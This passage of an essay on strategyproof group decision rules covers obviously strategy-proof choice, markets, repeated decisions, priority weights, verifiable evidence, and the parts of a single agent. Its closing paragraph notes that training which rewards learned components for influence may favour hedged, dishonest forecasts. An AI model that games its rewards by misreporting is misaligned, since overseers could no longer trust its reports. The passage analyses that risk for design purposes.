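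The rules also rely on state-independent utilities. If utilities can vary freely with the state, an agent's preferences no longer determine a probability, and only constant assignments remain.

Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, impose a stricter standard, meant for people who may not see that honesty is best. Whenever an agent makes a choice, the worst possible result of honesty must be at least as good as the best possible result of a lie. They prove that the only unanimous rules that meet this standard are dictatorships.

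Even a constant rule fails the stricter standard. Suppose Ann chooses the site if horse 1 wins, which she considers 60% likely, and Bob chooses otherwise. If Ann honestly names $a$ and Bob names $c$, she expects 0.6. If she names $b$ and Bob names $a$, she expects 0.994. She would still do better by naming $a$ in either case, but she has to consider each of Bob's choices separately to see this. If Bob goes first, Ann's choice becomes obvious but his does not. The vote on the cake meets the stricter standard. A vote against the bet always leads to the split, and a vote for it leads to the split or the bet, so an owner who wants the bet risks nothing by voting for it.

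### Money, repetition and evidence

Bahel and Sprumont leave money out because modern societies keep it separate from voting, so that rich and poor citizens count equally. That reason is weaker for business partners, who can charge each other for influence or trade. But ordinary trade does not guarantee honesty either. If Alice and Bob each start with $50 and trade bets on the colour at a price that balances supply and demand, they reach the same division of the $100 as before, and Alice gains by the same misreport. Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that competitive markets are not strategyproof in general. But in a market with hundreds of traders, Alice's report would hardly move the price, so she would gain almost nothing by lying.

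Groups that make many decisions can limit how often each member claims to care strongly. If the planner knows that a typical member has strong views on one decision in five, each member can be allowed to claim strong views on only one in five. Bahel and Sprumont mention several such schemes, including one by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein, and point out that the planner needs statistics about people's preferences to design them. Honesty is also a member's best strategy only given what they expect of the others, whereas under a strategyproof rule it is best whatever the others do.

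Priority weights give owners some incentive to report honestly when the robot divides many cakes. Each new colour multiplies an owner's weight by the probability that the owner reported for it, so the logarithm of the weight changes by a strictly proper score. By Alice's beliefs, her weight relative to Bob's will grow by an average factor of about 5.8 per cake if she is honest, and 4.0 if she always reports 50%. But she expects to outweigh Bob within a few cakes either way, so she loses little from the slower growth, and reporting 50% protects her if the first cake is green.

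Evidence that others can check is more effective. If Bob has the baker's order, he can show it to Alice, so she doesn't have to rely on the probability he reports. He might hide an order for a red cake, but if Alice knows he has the order, she can also learn something from his refusal to show it. Evidence cannot settle disagreements that come from different priors, though, because nobody can produce a document that proves what their prior was.

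### Parts of a single agent

Whether the parts of a single agent have an incentive to misreport depends on what the parts are. Levi's undecided person has no reason to misreport the probabilities or utilities still under consideration, since these are all that person's own unsettled views. Each department of a firm, however, has a budget to defend and knows things the others do not, so it may gain by misreporting.

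*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulates a system whose agents hold separate pieces of information and learn to make forecasts that earn high scores. The system repeatedly chooses among several options and observes only the result of the option it takes, so its agents face the same problem as the energy experts. Wang and Pfeiffer therefore score the agents' forecasts with strictly proper decision scoring rules.

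A designer, unlike a government with its citizens, can choose what each component's rewards depend on, and can reward it only for accurate forecasts so that it has no other stake in the decision. But if training rewards components for the influence they gain under priority weights, it may favour hedged reports like Alice's, even if no component represents the difference between honest and false reports.
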